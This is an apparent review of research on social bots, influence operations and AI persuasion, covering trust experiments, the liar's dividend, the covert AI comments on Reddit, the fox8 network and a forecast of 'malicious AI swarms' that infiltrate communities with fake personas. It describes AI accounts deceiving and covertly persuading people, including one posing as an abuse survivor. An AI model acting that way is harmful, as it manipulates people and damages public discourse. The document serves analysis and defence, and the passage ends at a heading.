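The study aims to measure cause and effect, but people chose whether to reply to the bots. Someone already getting into angry arguments about a protest would be more likely to answer a bot, and also more likely to sound negative over the next month. The researchers matched people on measures such as follower and post counts, which would not capture this. The difference between the two groups' trends in tone before the contact was also close to statistical significance (p = 0.076).

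In their later study, *Social bots weaken activist cohesion*, Li, Vasarhelyi and Vedres (2026) looked at whether bots weaken the ties between activists. They mapped who retweeted whom at the peak of the Black Lives Matter protests on 7 and 8 June 2020, and again among the same users on 1 and 2 September. For each of 3,291 people, they calculated the share of possible pairs among the person's human contacts that were connected. Four contacts form six possible pairs, so if three of those pairs were connected, the score would be 0.5. They also measured how densely people were connected within 642 small communities.

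Communities with more links between people and bots in June had lost more of their human connections by September. For individuals, the relationship was weaker and was no longer statistically significant once the researchers controlled for each person's support for the movement.

Li and colleagues also report that the damage was concentrated among supporters. They found this pattern among individuals, but it disappeared when they counted only retweets about Black Lives Matter in September. The difference between more and less supportive communities was not statistically significant at any of the three bot thresholds they tried.

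This evidence is correlational, and virality could also explain it. A viral post attracts both bots and strangers who have little else in common, and those strangers would drift apart over the summer even if the bots had no influence on them.

The researchers classified 55 per cent of the accounts at the core of the protest network as bots, far above the usual estimates for Twitter. Some were probably activists who posted often. If so, the researchers left real people out of their human network and counted contact with them as exposure to bots. The finding that bots weaken movements is worth testing again, but the paper's warning that bots could make movements disappear goes well beyond the data.

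### Silence in simulations

The "spiral of silence" is the theory that people who think they are in a minority keep quiet, which makes their side look even smaller and silences more of them. Suppose 50 people support a new tramline, 50 oppose it, and all of them say so online. Someone then adds four bots to the opponents' side, so 50 of the 104 visible opinions, or 48 per cent, are in favour. Five hesitant supporters speak only when at least half of the visible opinions agree with them, so they stop. That leaves 45 out of 99 in favour, or about 45 per cent. Another five, who need at least 46 per cent, then stop as well, and so on, until the tramline has lost its visible support although nobody has changed their mind.

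Ross, Pilz and colleagues (2019), in *Are social bots a real threat?*, simulated this process in a network, drawing on earlier research into how individuals behave. In a highly polarised setting, bots making up 2 to 4 per cent of participants could be enough to change which opinion dominated in two out of three cases. The result depended on the bots' position in the network and how densely it was connected.

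The simulation shows that such a reversal is possible, but not that it has happened. In the tram example, the result depends on how easily people are silenced. If the most hesitant supporters had kept talking until their side fell to 40 per cent, four bots would have silenced nobody. Bots also have to be visible, and many real ones have almost no human audience. Keijzer and Mäs, in *The strength of weak bots*, found that bots with little direct contact with people can still spread falsehoods, but this result also comes from a simulation.

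Data from real platforms show little sign that bots generally silence people. Extinction Rebellion activists tweeted less after contact with some bots and more after contact with others. According to INFORMS's *Research Finds AI-Powered Bots Increase Social Media Post Engagement* (2025), a bot that commented on posts on the Chinese platform Weibo increased other people's engagement with those posts but did not get users to post more overall. That bot wasn't part of an influence operation, and one that insulted people might well have a different effect.

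### Do politicians mistake fake opinion for real opinion?

Warren and colleagues argue that an operation could change policy without persuading any voters, if politicians see a view everywhere online and conclude that their supporters hold it. They cite research on Twitter which found that legislators tend to take up subjects the public is already discussing, and respond especially to their own supporters. The argument is plausible because a politician who follows online discussion could also follow a distorted version of it.

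Their main example is Marjorie Taylor Greene, then a Republican member of Congress, who linked to Storm-1516's false story about Zelensky's yachts and called aid to Ukraine a corrupt "money scheme". This is good evidence that the story reached her and that she found it useful. It doesn't show that she had misjudged her voters' views, and she had opposed the aid before the story appeared. JD Vance's use of the story has the same limitation.

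The Ohio study fits the argument better, because campaigns seemed to respond to bots more than the press or the public did. But the bots often followed the public's interests, so a campaign that took up the same issues may have been responding to real voters. None of these studies surveyed politicians about what they thought public opinion was, or compared their answers with polls.

Warren and colleagues also note that support for Ukraine fell among Republican-leaning Americans over the two years before their study, so a Republican who concluded from posts on X that the party's voters were turning against Ukraine would have been right. Storm-1516 may have contributed to that decline, but only by changing what voters believed.

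## Effects on public trust

An influence operation can damage trust even if nobody believes its posts. People may start to suspect that other users are fake, doubt true news reports, or stop believing that an election was fair. Politicians who falsely call true stories fake can add to the damage, as can officials and journalists who exaggerate the threat. Most of the evidence comes from survey experiments, which measure people's attitudes soon after they read something, so little is known about how long any loss of trust lasts.

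### Suspecting other users

In *Asymmetrical perceptions of partisan political bots*, Yan, Yang and colleagues (2020) asked 656 people to distinguish bots with partisan personas from humans on Twitter. Participants found conservative profiles more confusing, and Republicans did worse than Democrats. Republicans were more likely to mistake conservative bots for humans, while Democrats were more likely to mistake conservative humans for bots.

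Mistaking a bot for a human ally leaves people open to manipulation, and mistaking a human opponent for a bot leads them to dismiss a real person. The difference between the parties may depend on the profiles the researchers chose, since more convincing liberal bots might have fooled more Democrats. But suspicion of opponents is not limited to one party. *Not our kind of crowd!*, a survey of 452 Twitter users, found that people tended to associate the dangers of bots with their political adversaries rather than see them as a threat to everyone.

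Someone who is fairly good at spotting bots can still be wrong about most of the accounts they suspect, as a detection program can. Suppose a woman argues with 100 accounts, 10 of which are bots. If she recognises seven of the bots but also suspects 30 per cent of the humans, she will suspect 34 accounts, 27 of which belong to people. If she never finds out which suspicions were wrong, she could easily conclude that a third of her opponents are fake.

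In *Exposure to social bots amplifies perceptual biases and regulation propensity*, Yan, Yang and colleagues (2023) tested how looking for bots affects people's beliefs about them. In two experiments, participants judged whether each of 20 profiles was a bot or a human, without being told which answers were right. Some saw a mixture of political and non-political profiles, and the bots were easy to tell from humans for half of this group and hard for the other half. Others saw only political profiles, where bots were also hard to tell from humans. Everyone answered the same questions before and after the task.

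| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Estimated share of social media accounts that are bots | 31.9% | 37.8% |
| Confidence in recognising bots (1 to 7) | 4.8 | 4.2 |
| Perceived influence of bots on other people (1 to 5) | 3.1 | 3.5 |
| Perceived influence of bots on oneself (1 to 5) | 2.0 | 2.3 |
| Support for the strictest regulation | 27.1% | 38.6% |

Participants' first estimate was already well above researchers' estimate of 9 to 15 per cent for Twitter, and above the 20 per cent Elon Musk had suggested. Participants therefore probably overestimated how common bots are. The size of the error is unclear because nobody knows the true share across social media, and many people use "bot" for trolls and spammers as well as automated accounts.

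Before the task, differences in participants' confidence accounted for about 1 per cent of the variation in their accuracy, and afterwards there was no clear relationship. Participants whose confidence rose during the task did slightly worse than the others. Someone who is certain that they are arguing with a bot is therefore not much more likely to be right.

Participants also thought that bots influenced other people more than themselves. Psychologists call this the third-person effect, and it also appears in surveys about false information. Bertelsmann Stiftung's *Disconcerted Public* (2024) found that 70 per cent of respondents in Germany saw at least a moderately high risk that disinformation would influence other people's opinions, but only 16 per cent considered themselves vulnerable. Some respondents may really be hard to fool, but most people can't be much less vulnerable than everyone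 else. This matters for politics because people who think that their opponents have been manipulated have less reason to listen to them.

The increase in support for strict regulation was linked to falling confidence and to a growing belief that bots influence others. It had no clear link to changes in the estimated number of bots, and all these factors together explained only about 3 per cent of the variation. Yan and colleagues describe such preferences as "not entirely rational", which is a little harsh, since a person who finds the task harder than expected has learned something about whether users can protect themselves. But the result still means that a poll taken just after a bot scandal could overstate lasting support for new laws.

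The experiments had no control group, so some people may have changed their answers only because the researchers asked the same questions twice. A group that judged ordinary profiles without any mention of bots might have shown how much of the change was due to the bots themselves. Participants were also told to look for bots, so the changes may reflect the instruction to be suspicious, which is closer to reading a warning about bots than to encountering one unknowingly.

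### Dismissing true stories as fake

If people know that fakes are common, a politician caught doing something embarrassing can falsely claim that the evidence is fake. The legal scholars Bobby Chesney and Danielle Citron called the benefit of such a lie the "liar's dividend". *The Liar's Dividend* (Schiff, Schiff and Bueno, 2024) measured it in five experiments with 15,287 American adults.

Participants read or watched a report of a real scandal in which one of four politicians, two from each party, had made insensitive or embarrassing remarks. The researchers chose politicians who were no longer in office or running for it. In four of the experiments, some participants then saw no response from the politician. Others saw an invented statement in which the politician said the story was false or, if they had watched a video, that it was a deepfake (a fake made with AI). In one version of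 the statement, the politician emphasised that nobody can tell what is true any more. In the other, the politician blamed opponents and called on supporters for their backing.

Both statements raised support for the politician when made in response to written stories. In the two experiments that also included video, the appeal to uncertainty raised support by 0.19 and 0.24 standard deviations compared with silence, and the attack on opponents raised it by 0.15 and 0.21. In the first of these experiments, 44 per cent of those who saw no response said they would not support the politician, compared with between 32 and 34 per cent of those who read either denial.

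The same statements mostly failed to raise support when the evidence was on video. The only exception was the attack on opponents in the second experiment, which raised support by 0.14 standard deviations. This experiment took place just after the 2022 midterm elections, when party loyalties may have been stronger. The share of people who had not heard of deepfakes had also fallen, from 22 per cent in February 2021 to 8 per cent in November 2022. AI video has become much more convincing since then, so a politician who called a genuine recording fake might do better today than in these experiments.

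The benefit of claiming misinformation may not depend on an environment full of fakes. In a separate experiment, Schiff and colleagues compared this claim with an apology and with a simple denial that didn't mention misinformation. Claiming misinformation worked better than apologising, but the researchers describe it only as "at least as effective" as the simple denial. Politicians denied true stories long before social media. If an ordinary denial works about as well, then much of the benefit comes from denying the story, and less of it is due to bots and deepfakes.

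The experiments may also overstate what a politician could gain in practice. The researchers removed most signs of which news organisation reported the scandal, and a story from a trusted newspaper would be harder to deny. Participants also heard the denial without a reply from journalists. In another experiment, Schiff and colleagues found that a fact-check could eliminate the gain.

Politicians' claims that a story was misinformation generally didn't reduce trust in the media, although the researchers had expected them to. People who became more supportive of the politician didn't consistently stop believing the story either. Some may have wanted an excuse to forgive a politician they already liked and found it in the denial. The evidence is therefore clearer for a loss of accountability than for a loss of trust in news.

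### Doubting elections

Voters can lose confidence in an election after hearing that a foreign government tried to influence it, even if the attempt changed no votes. *Public Opinion and Foreign Electoral Intervention* (Tomz and Weeks, 2020) studies this reaction in the United States. Tomz and Weeks explained the main experiment in a newspaper article, *What Americans really think about foreign interference in U.S. elections* (2019).

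In March and April 2018, 2,948 American adults read a scenario about the 2024 presidential election that involved China, Turkey or Pakistan. One group read that the country had stayed out of the election, a second that it had endorsed a candidate, and a third that it had also threatened consequences if that candidate lost. A fourth group read that it had intervened more directly, by giving money, spreading true or false information, or hacking voting machines. The party the country supported was chosen at random, and its preferred candidate always won.

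Only 5 per cent of participants disapproved of the foreign country's behaviour when it stayed out. Disapproval was 35 percentage points higher when it made an endorsement, 75 points higher when it spread damaging information that was true, and 81 points higher when it spread lies. Most people evidently object to a foreign government's involvement even if it tells the truth.

The effect on trust depended heavily on who benefited. When the foreign country used endorsements or threats to help the Republican, Democrats' trust in the result and faith in American democracy fell by 22 to 45 points. Their trust barely changed when it helped the Democrat in the same way. Republicans reacted in much the same way when the parties were reversed. Direct action damaged trust more than endorsements or threats did, and the partisan difference remained.

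Supporters of a losing candidate often trust an election less even without foreign interference. The study can separate this effect from the reaction to interference because some participants read that the same party had won without foreign help. Its main weakness is that participants were told to treat the interference as fact. In a real election, the winner would probably deny it, experts would argue about the evidence, and many people would never hear of it. The fall of 45 points is therefore better read as an estimate of what could happen if voters were convinced, rather than a forecast. The scenarios also didn't describe fake accounts, although they did describe the spread of false information, which is similar.

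When Tomz and Weeks told people about interference that had never happened, those people's trust still fell. An operation could exploit this by making itself look more powerful than it is. The Russian operation Matryoshka, for example, emailed fact-checkers about its own fake videos. Its operators may have wanted coverage that would spread the false stories or make Russian propaganda look unavoidable, though their motive is hard to establish from the emails. News coverage of such a campaign that omits how few people saw the videos could do more than the videos themselves to convince voters that an election was manipulated.

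Doubts about elections also have domestic causes. After the 2018 midterms, when prominent Republicans made unsupported allegations of voter fraud, a team that included Lyons, Nyhan and Reifler exposed Americans to such claims in a national survey experiment. The claims reduced confidence in election integrity but not support for democracy. People can think an election was dishonest and still want elections, and may want them very much if they believe their side was cheated. Because politicians can openly reduce confidence in elections, a fall in confidence after an election is poor evidence that a foreign operation was responsible.

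After a court annulled Romania's 2024 presidential election, voters had reason to distrust either the first-round result or the court, depending on how strong they thought the evidence was that an online campaign had decided that round.

### The effect of warnings

If learning about manipulation lowers trust, warnings about it may cause some of the damage they are meant to prevent. HIIG, a Berlin research institute that studies the internet and society, argues for balanced warnings. It cites studies suggesting that indiscriminate warnings can weaken trust in the media and make people doubt accurate information. It also cites a 2024 paper by Andreas Jungherr and Adrian Rauchfleisch, who compared two ways of describing the threat.

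In May 2022, Jungherr and Rauchfleisch assigned 1,790 Americans to read an alarming article about disinformation, a balanced one, or nothing. Both articles described the same studies of how false news spreads and what people think about it. The balanced article added research showing that few people see much false news and that its effects are limited. Participants then answered questions on seven-point scales.

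The alarming article raised the perceived threat of disinformation by 0.17 points compared with reading nothing. It lowered satisfaction with how American democracy works by 0.19 points (95 per cent interval from 0.01 to 0.37) and increased support for restricting online speech, also by 0.19 points. It had no clear effect on willingness to accept election results, support for open debate, or support for democracy as a system. The balanced article reduced the perceived threat by 0.81 points and had no clear effect on the other attitudes.

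The effects are small, and the two harmful ones barely reached statistical significance. Jungherr and Rauchfleisch expect them to grow as people hear repeated warnings, which is plausible but untested. Fear of disinformation probably wasn't what made people less satisfied, either. If it were, the balanced article should have made them more satisfied, because it reduced the perceived threat by much more than the alarming article raised it. Perhaps satisfaction with democracy falls more easily than it recovers, or perhaps a gloomy article about any national problem would have had the same effect.

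A later experiment casts some doubt on the value of balanced warnings. In October 2022, shortly before the midterms, researchers showed Americans infographics that described online election misinformation as either rare or widespread, and as either persuasive or unpersuasive. A comparison group saw no infographic. In the final sample of 2,177 people, those told that misinformation was widespread were less satisfied with democracy than the comparison group, but those told that it was rare and unpersuasive were the least satisfied of any group.

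Participants found that reassuring infographic less credible than the others, so it may have irritated people who had spent years hearing the opposite. Some may have been discouraged to learn that misinformation couldn't explain the state of American politics. The comparison is also flawed because only the people who saw an infographic had to pass a comprehension test, and those who passed may have differed from the comparison group in other ways. Still, the experiment is a reason not to assume that adding some context makes a warning harmless.

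None of this justifies staying silent about false stories or influence operations. A false story that nobody challenges can spread as news, and an official who hides an operation until after the vote may appear to have waited to see who won. Romania's president published the intelligence summaries only after the first round, so voters could not consider them before voting in it. Silence would also help politicians who falsely call true stories fake, since fact-checks can remove the benefit of doing so.

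The experiments mainly provide a reason to include an operation's reach in any warning about it. Voters who hear only that "Russia has made 500 fake videos" learn about the effort involved but have to guess how many people watched. If most of the videos had almost no real viewers, saying so would give voters a better idea of the threat. But often nobody knows the reach when the warning is most needed, and an official who guesses could wrongly reassure people.

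### Chinese accounts and American data centres

Reports of foreign bots can cast suspicion on real people, as the argument over American data centres in 2026 shows. In June of that year, OpenAI described Chinese attempts to influence the debate. Nickel, Khorram and Wendler (2026) wrote in *OpenAI says China launched influence campaign to shape US attitudes* that the findings would probably fuel Republicans' and AI supporters' claims of foreign meddling, even though OpenAI had seen no evidence that the campaigns had influenced public opinion on a wide scale.

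X's announcement in August covered many more accounts, but only about 200 of the 200,000 had posted on the subject. According to TechSpot's *X says China used hundreds of bot accounts to amplify fears* (2026), X did not say what the others were posting. At least two of the images X published had already appeared in OpenAI's June report, so counting the two disclosures as independent discoveries would overestimate the campaign.

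X said that the accounts could manipulate "a legitimate debate". A supporter of data centres could easily omit that the debate is legitimate and dismiss opponents as bots or people fooled by bots. This would be a form of liar's dividend aimed at a group of critics instead of a news story. Schiff and colleagues tested only denials of scandals, so their results don't show how well this tactic would work.

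The Chinese posts' complaint about electricity bills also had a factual basis. A Bloomberg analysis cited by TechSpot found that prices had risen by as much as 267 per cent in areas near data centres. Other things also affect electricity prices, so people can reasonably disagree about how much of the increase data centres caused. But a complaint isn't false just because a fake account repeats it, and most of the Americans who shared this one had no connection to China.

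Sarah Rogers, the State Department's under secretary for public diplomacy, welcomed X's announcement as "a shift toward counterspeech and exposure". DiResta also welcomed the takedown, but objected that this was not a shift, since Twitter and outside researchers had done the same for years. Around the same time, Rogers was presenting documents about one such project, on the 2020 election, as proof of censorship. DiResta, who helped run the project, says the State Department sent it 15 relevant tips and did not request a removal in any of them. In Tomz and Weeks's experiment, people's reactions to foreign interference depended on which side it helped. If their trust in an investigation depends on this too, further disclosures may do little to settle the argument.

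In November, Political Wire reported that voters had sided against data centres in nearly every local ballot measure about them. The votes show that real people opposed data centres, not just fake accounts. The results don't show whether any of those voters had seen a Chinese post. But residents near proposed sites had reasons to object, including traffic and the loss of farmland, that didn't depend on anything they read on X.

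## What language models change

Language models can do much of the work that the Internet Research Agency hired people to do, such as writing posts, translating them and replying to strangers in character. Influence operations already use these models, and in experiments the best models change people's minds more than expert humans do. Nobody has yet measured a comparable effect from fake accounts on a real platform.

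### Cost and volume

The Internet Research Agency had 400 people producing almost 1,000 items a week at its busiest, around the 2016 American election, according to *Large language models can consistently generate high-quality content for election disinformation operations*. That is only two or three items per person a week, so either the count leaves out much of the output or most of the staff were doing other work. These figures are therefore a poor guide to how much labour a language model would save.

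Better evidence comes from DC Weekly, the fake Washington newspaper that carried the Cartier story about Olena Zelenska. *Generative propaganda* (Wack, Ehrett and colleagues, 2025) examined what happened when its operators adopted AI. Until September 2023, the site mostly copied articles from outlets such as the partisan American site The Gateway Pundit and the Russian state broadcaster RT, changing little except the name of the publication. From 20 September, the operators used a language model to rewrite articles from Fox News and Russian state media. The date is clear because they failed to delete some of the model's notes. In one note, the model described the article as favouring Republicans and Donald Trump, as instructed. Other notes contained scores for the source article's importance, so the operators were apparently also using AI to choose what to publish.

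Wack and colleagues collected 22,889 articles from April to November 2023, a period in which the website they studied adopted AI. The site then published 2.4 times as many articles a day, on a wider range of topics. Because output had dipped in the two months before the site adopted AI, they used the busier months before the dip for comparison.

The operators may have changed something else at the same time. Faster writing is also an unlikely explanation for the increase, because copying an article takes even less work than rewriting it. The operators more likely gained from automating the choice of articles and from having more sources, since a model could translate Russian reports and add the desired slant to mainstream ones. The increase measures the operators' effort, and Wack and colleagues did not measure how many people read the site. Its routine articles probably served mainly to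 make it look like a real newspaper when it published an invented story.

### Believability

Wack and colleagues also tested whether the AI articles were less convincing. They randomly chose ten articles about the war in Ukraine from each period and ran a survey experiment with 880 American adults, who rated their agreement with an article's main claim and the credibility of the site. Articles from both periods substantially raised agreement. The older ones were slightly more persuasive, but the difference was not statistically significant. Participants rated the site about equally credible whichever period the articles came from.

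The operators therefore published much more without an obvious loss of quality. But they had copied the older articles from other outlets, so the experiment compares a model with those outlets' writers, not with the operators themselves. It also used only 20 articles on one subject.

Language models can argue for both true and false claims. *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) reports on 3,996 Americans who discussed a conspiracy theory they were unsure about with a model that argued for or against it. The models could substantially raise or lower belief, and the researchers found no consistent advantage for the truth. A later correction reversed the increase in belief. Telling the model to give only accurate information made it much less effective at promoting conspiracies, but someone running an influence operation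 would have no reason to do that. GPT-5.2 almost always refused to promote them, but an operator could switch to another model.

Participants in the same research wrote mock social media posts. Conversations against a conspiracy theory had a large effect on what they wrote, while conversations promoting it had little. This matters because a false story spreads only if people repeat it, and the conversations promoting the theory seem to have changed what people believed more than what they were willing to post.

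### More posts or better accounts?

Language models save operators labour, which they can use to publish more or to make each account more convincing. DiResta (2026), in *Production, Persuasion, and Power*, says that AI can increase the quantity and quality of foreign campaigns, but that their influence on public opinion is still in question.

In 2026, how much operators published seems to have depended on the kind of material. The Russian operation Matryoshka released fake videos in large numbers, while the pro-Russian and pro-Chinese accounts that Two Six Technologies tracked on X posted less than they had in 2024. That drop would fit the advice about believable personas in the Chinese work report that OpenAI found, but AI may not have caused it, because some of those accounts don't use AI to write.

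News Arena's *Why malicious AI swarms are newest threat to democracy* (2026) describes "fox8", an early network of more than 1,000 Twitter accounts that used AI-written posts to promote cryptocurrency scams. The accounts held realistic discussions with each other and with real users, and detectors such as Botometer could not tell them from people. Researchers found the network in mid-2023 only because some accounts had posted ChatGPT's refusals to follow instructions. According to the article, the network gained a significant following by tricking Twitter's recommendation system, but the article does not give figures for how many followers were real.

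### Persuasion in conversation

A model can also hold a separate conversation with each person, which no troll farm could afford to do for millions of voters. *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet* (Simon, 2026) describes a British experiment with more than 42,000 people and 19 models. Conversations moved opinions by about 10 points on a 100-point scale, 41 to 52 per cent more than a single written message did. Models that gave more facts were more persuasive, while tailoring arguments to a person's attitudes and demographics made little difference. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) reports that seven newer models, tested on 19,145 people, were more persuasive than standard campaign advertisements.

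*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared how persuasive models and skilled people are. Participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text for about 14 minutes, and rated it again. The researchers did not tell participants whether their partner was a person or a model. A comparison group chatted with a model about a non-political topic.

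| Persuader | Increase in agreement, compared with non-political chat |
|---|---|
| Ordinary online workers | 4.7 points |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 points |
| Best performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 points |
| Elite competitive debaters | 8.3 points |
| The same debaters after coaching | 9.7 points |
| AI models | about 13 points |

The debaters included four world champions. They chose the topics, did about eight hours of paid research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. For the coached round, they could practise against the AI that had beaten them and see what it would have written in their place.

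In another experiment, participants could give some of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. Talking to a model raised the average donation by 21 pence, compared with 7 pence for canvassers from a firm that used to raise money for the charity.

The models' advantage seems to come from the amount of information they provide. Their replies averaged 294 words and arrived in under a second, whereas the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When the researchers limited the models to human length and speed, the number of checkable claims per conversation fell from about 37 to 12, and the models did no better than the coached debaters. Across the experiments, the total number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims, and participants mostly could not tell which claims were false.

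This makes the result less alarming for social media, where most replies are short. A fake account that posts 294 words within a second would also be obviously automated. But even the restricted models matched elite debaters, and an operator could run thousands of them for far less than it would cost to hire equally skilled people.

When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again after five to ten months, the models' effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 (95 per cent interval 0.4 to 3.3), and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. The effect on donations had also disappeared after four and a half months.

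### From a paid study to a feed

People in these experiments agreed to take part, and the researchers paid them to read and reply, whereas someone scrolling through a feed loses nothing by ignoring a stranger's post. People who volunteer to discuss politics may also hold their views less firmly than those who wouldn't.

Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested persuasion during ordinary chatbot use. They randomly assigned 3,160 people to three groups and gave everyone a chatbot for eight weeks. In one group, the chatbot covertly argued against each person's view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up. The other two groups had an unmodified chatbot, and one of them also had a single, openly persuasive conversation at the end.

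Eight weeks of covert argument moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations, or about 1 percentage point on a yes-or-no question about the policy. The one open conversation moved it by 0.36 standard deviations, or 21 points. The covert effect may have been small because people rarely discuss economic policy with a chatbot at any length. Secrecy itself is an unlikely reason. In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026), people were harder to persuade when they knew that a chatbot intended to persuade them, so hiding the intention should have helped.

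Users had chosen to consult that chatbot and presumably trusted it more than they would trust a stranger's account, so a fake account may be less persuasive. But a fake account can raise the subject at any time, whereas the chatbot could address it only when it came up. The effect of fake accounts could therefore exceed the 1-point result, though that result is a much better guide to them than the 21-point one.

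Political campaigns have also struggled to get people's attention. CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* reported that some American campaigns used AI in 2026 to hold text conversations with voters, mostly to hear from more of them but sometimes to persuade them. *Where is all the AI persuasion?* (Tadepalli, 2026) reports that only 1.7 per cent of the voters targeted by one campaign replied, and that between 10 and 20 per cent of those who replied stayed in the conversation for an hour or more.

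Suppose a campaign texts 100,000 voters and gets the same response rate. It would receive 1,700 replies, of which 170 to 340 would become long conversations. If those worked as well as the open conversation in the chatbot experiment, they would change a net 36 to 71 minds. If every exchange worked that well, however brief, the total would be 357. The campaign would therefore change the minds of 0.04 to 0.36 per cent of the people it texted. Kalla and Broockman's best guess for ordinary campaign contact in a general election, about 0.13 per cent, is within that range, although votes for candidates are probably harder to change than opinions on a policy.

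The cost of reaching people also limits how much campaigns can save by using language models. Simon cites an estimate that, with this cost included, persuading one voter costs between $48 and $75 with a language model, compared with $100 for traditional campaigning. That saving would be useful to a campaign, but it is much smaller than the fall in the cost of writing.

### The undisclosed experiment on Reddit

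Researchers at the University of Zurich came closest to testing whether AI can persuade strangers on a real platform. From late 2024 to early 2025, they used fake accounts to post AI-written comments on r/changemyview, a Reddit forum where people post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. Users award a "delta" to a comment that changes their mind. In a summary that circulated in 2025, the researchers reported that the AI comments earned deltas three to six times as often as human comments.

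The forum's users had not consented and did not know that the accounts were fake. When the moderators revealed the experiment in April 2025, they objected that it broke the forum's rules and had manipulated people who came for honest discussion. Some accounts had described invented experiences, and one had posed as a survivor of sexual assault. For some comments, the researchers had used a model to guess personal details about a user from the user's earlier posts. The researchers replied that they had checked the comments for harm before posting them, and that the risk of AI manipulation was important enough to justify the study. After public criticism, they decided not to publish the study. The researchers have never been publicly identified, according to *How Far Did They Go?* (2026), an analysis of the AI accounts' tactics.

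The moderators had the better argument. Other people's manipulation of the forum did not entitle the researchers to add their own, and users seeking advice or sympathy could have been hurt by false stories about abuse. However, it is hard to get the same evidence with consent, because people who know they are in a study pay closer attention than users of a feed do.

The result is less relevant to ordinary feeds than it appears. People who post on r/changemyview have asked strangers to argue with them and expect to read the replies, so the accounts already had their attention. The human comments used for comparison came from whoever replied, including people who made little effort. A delta records only what someone said at the time, and the person may have returned to their old opinion a week later.

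### The forecast of AI swarms

In *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* (2025; published in *Science* in 2026), Schroeder, Cha and colleagues predict that these swarms will be a bigger change than cheaper text. They define a malicious AI swarm as a group of AI-controlled agents that keep their identities and memories over time, pursue a shared goal while varying what they write, adapt to people's responses, need little human supervision and can work on several platforms.

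Such a swarm might begin by mapping a platform's communities and choosing one, such as a group for parents in a particular town. Its accounts would join, talk about schools and weekend plans, and gain real followers over several months. They would then make the same political claim in different words and like one another's posts. Parents who saw a dozen apparently independent people agree might conclude that most of the group agreed, and move towards that view. The swarm would meanwhile test different versions of its message and keep the most successful ones.

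Schroeder and colleagues contrast this with the Internet Research Agency's 2016 campaign, which they say was limited by the cost and speed of human work. But that campaign's posts also reached mostly a small minority of users, and cheaper labour alone would not have changed that. Infiltration is the more important part of the forecast, because most fake accounts lack real followers. The evidence that infiltration would work comes mainly from simulations.

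Testing messages would be harder than Schroeder and colleagues imply in their forecast that swarms may run millions of small experiments. If one version of a message raised the share of viewers who reply from 1 to 2 per cent, a swarm would need about 2,300 real viewers per version to detect the difference reliably. To detect a one-point change in opinion, it would need about 17 times as many, and it would also have to find out what those people thought. A swarm could therefore learn quite quickly which messages get reactions, including angry replies, but it could not learn as quickly which ones change minds.

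Some other dangers in the forecast don't depend on persuasion. Thousands of AI accounts could harass a journalist, adapting their abuse to each reply, until the journalist stopped posting. Operators could also publish false stories for AI models to learn from, which Schroeder and colleagues call "LLM grooming". They point to the "Pravda" network, a group of pro-Russian websites with many duplicate articles and few human readers.

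Chatbots have repeated a story from an influence operation. The Council on Foreign Relations' *AI Chatbots Could Lend Influence Campaigns New Credibility* reports that Google's and Microsoft's AI tools repeated false claims from a Russia-linked video about James Talarico, the Democratic candidate in Texas's 2026 Senate race. A voter who distrusts an unknown account on X might believe the same claim from a chatbot. But the case doesn't show that anyone deliberately targeted the chatbots, or how many voters saw their answers.

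Schroeder and colleagues want to make swarms more expensive and easier to discover, since they don't expect to stop every swarm. They want platforms to monitor continuously for unusual coordination, submit to public audits and offer users an optional "AI shield" that labels or hides suspicious posts. AI companies would test how persuasive their models are, and an international "AI Influence Observatory" would collect and publish evidence of attacks. They also propose ways for people to prove they are human without giving their names, and rules to stop people earning money from posts that swarms spread. They acknowledge that detectors could mistake a genuine grassroots movement for a swarm, and that a swarm could abuse the shield by falsely reporting its opponents.

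### Capability without measured impact

Tadepalli objects that if AI were as persuasive in practice as in experiments, we should already see its effects. American campaigns spent at least $187 million on AI-generated advertisements for the 2026 midterms. Republicans spent about 90 per cent of that money but lost, and polls in key races had underestimated Democrats by about four points. He adds that the influence operations described in OpenAI's first report gained almost no real audience.

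The election results are weak evidence. A four-point polling error could easily hide a half-point gain from AI, and AI-generated advertisements do not show how well AI persuades people in conversation. OpenAI's first report is also from 2024, and the Russian operation Dark Clark has since spread much further. But Dark Clark used ChatGPT mainly for internal reports, so it is not evidence of AI persuasion either. Tadepalli's best evidence is the campaign in which more than 98 per cent of voters ignored the chatbot.

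His objection is stronger against claims about the present than against the forecast. None of the campaigns he describes had the features of a swarm, and a text message from a political campaign is very different from a remark by someone a voter has chatted with for months. *Automated Disinformation and Malicious AI Swarms* (Schroeder, Lutscher and colleagues, 2026) found no clear evidence that fully autonomous swarms were yet operating at scale. The failures so far therefore don't show that a swarm would fail, but there is also no successful swarm to support the forecast.

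A platform that found a working swarm could settle the disagreement by hiding the swarm's posts from a random half of users, then asking both halves what they thought about the subject of the posts and what they believed other people thought. If Schroeder and colleagues are right, users who could still see the posts would overestimate support for the swarm's view and gradually move towards it. If Tadepalli is right, the two halves would hardly differ, because most people would give the accounts too little attention to be influenced.

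A fair test would not rely on swarms that had given themselves away, as the fox8 accounts did. The platform could instead take a random sample of accounts active in political discussions and investigate each one thoroughly, using device and login records. If it found a swarm with thousands of real followers and no measurable effect on them, that would be strong evidence against the forecast. Another clumsy network that nobody followed would provide almost no evidence either way.

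## Policy responses and the evidence for them

Governments and platforms have tried to make fake accounts more expensive, limit how far their posts spread, require operators to disclose which accounts are automated, and put platforms under outside supervision. Some governments also fund agencies to find foreign operations and warn the public. A few of these measures probably raise operators' costs or slow the sharing of false posts. There is hardly any evidence on whether they reduce the number of voters an operation reaches, and even less on whether they prevent operations from changing people's opinions or votes.

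### Making fake accounts more expensive

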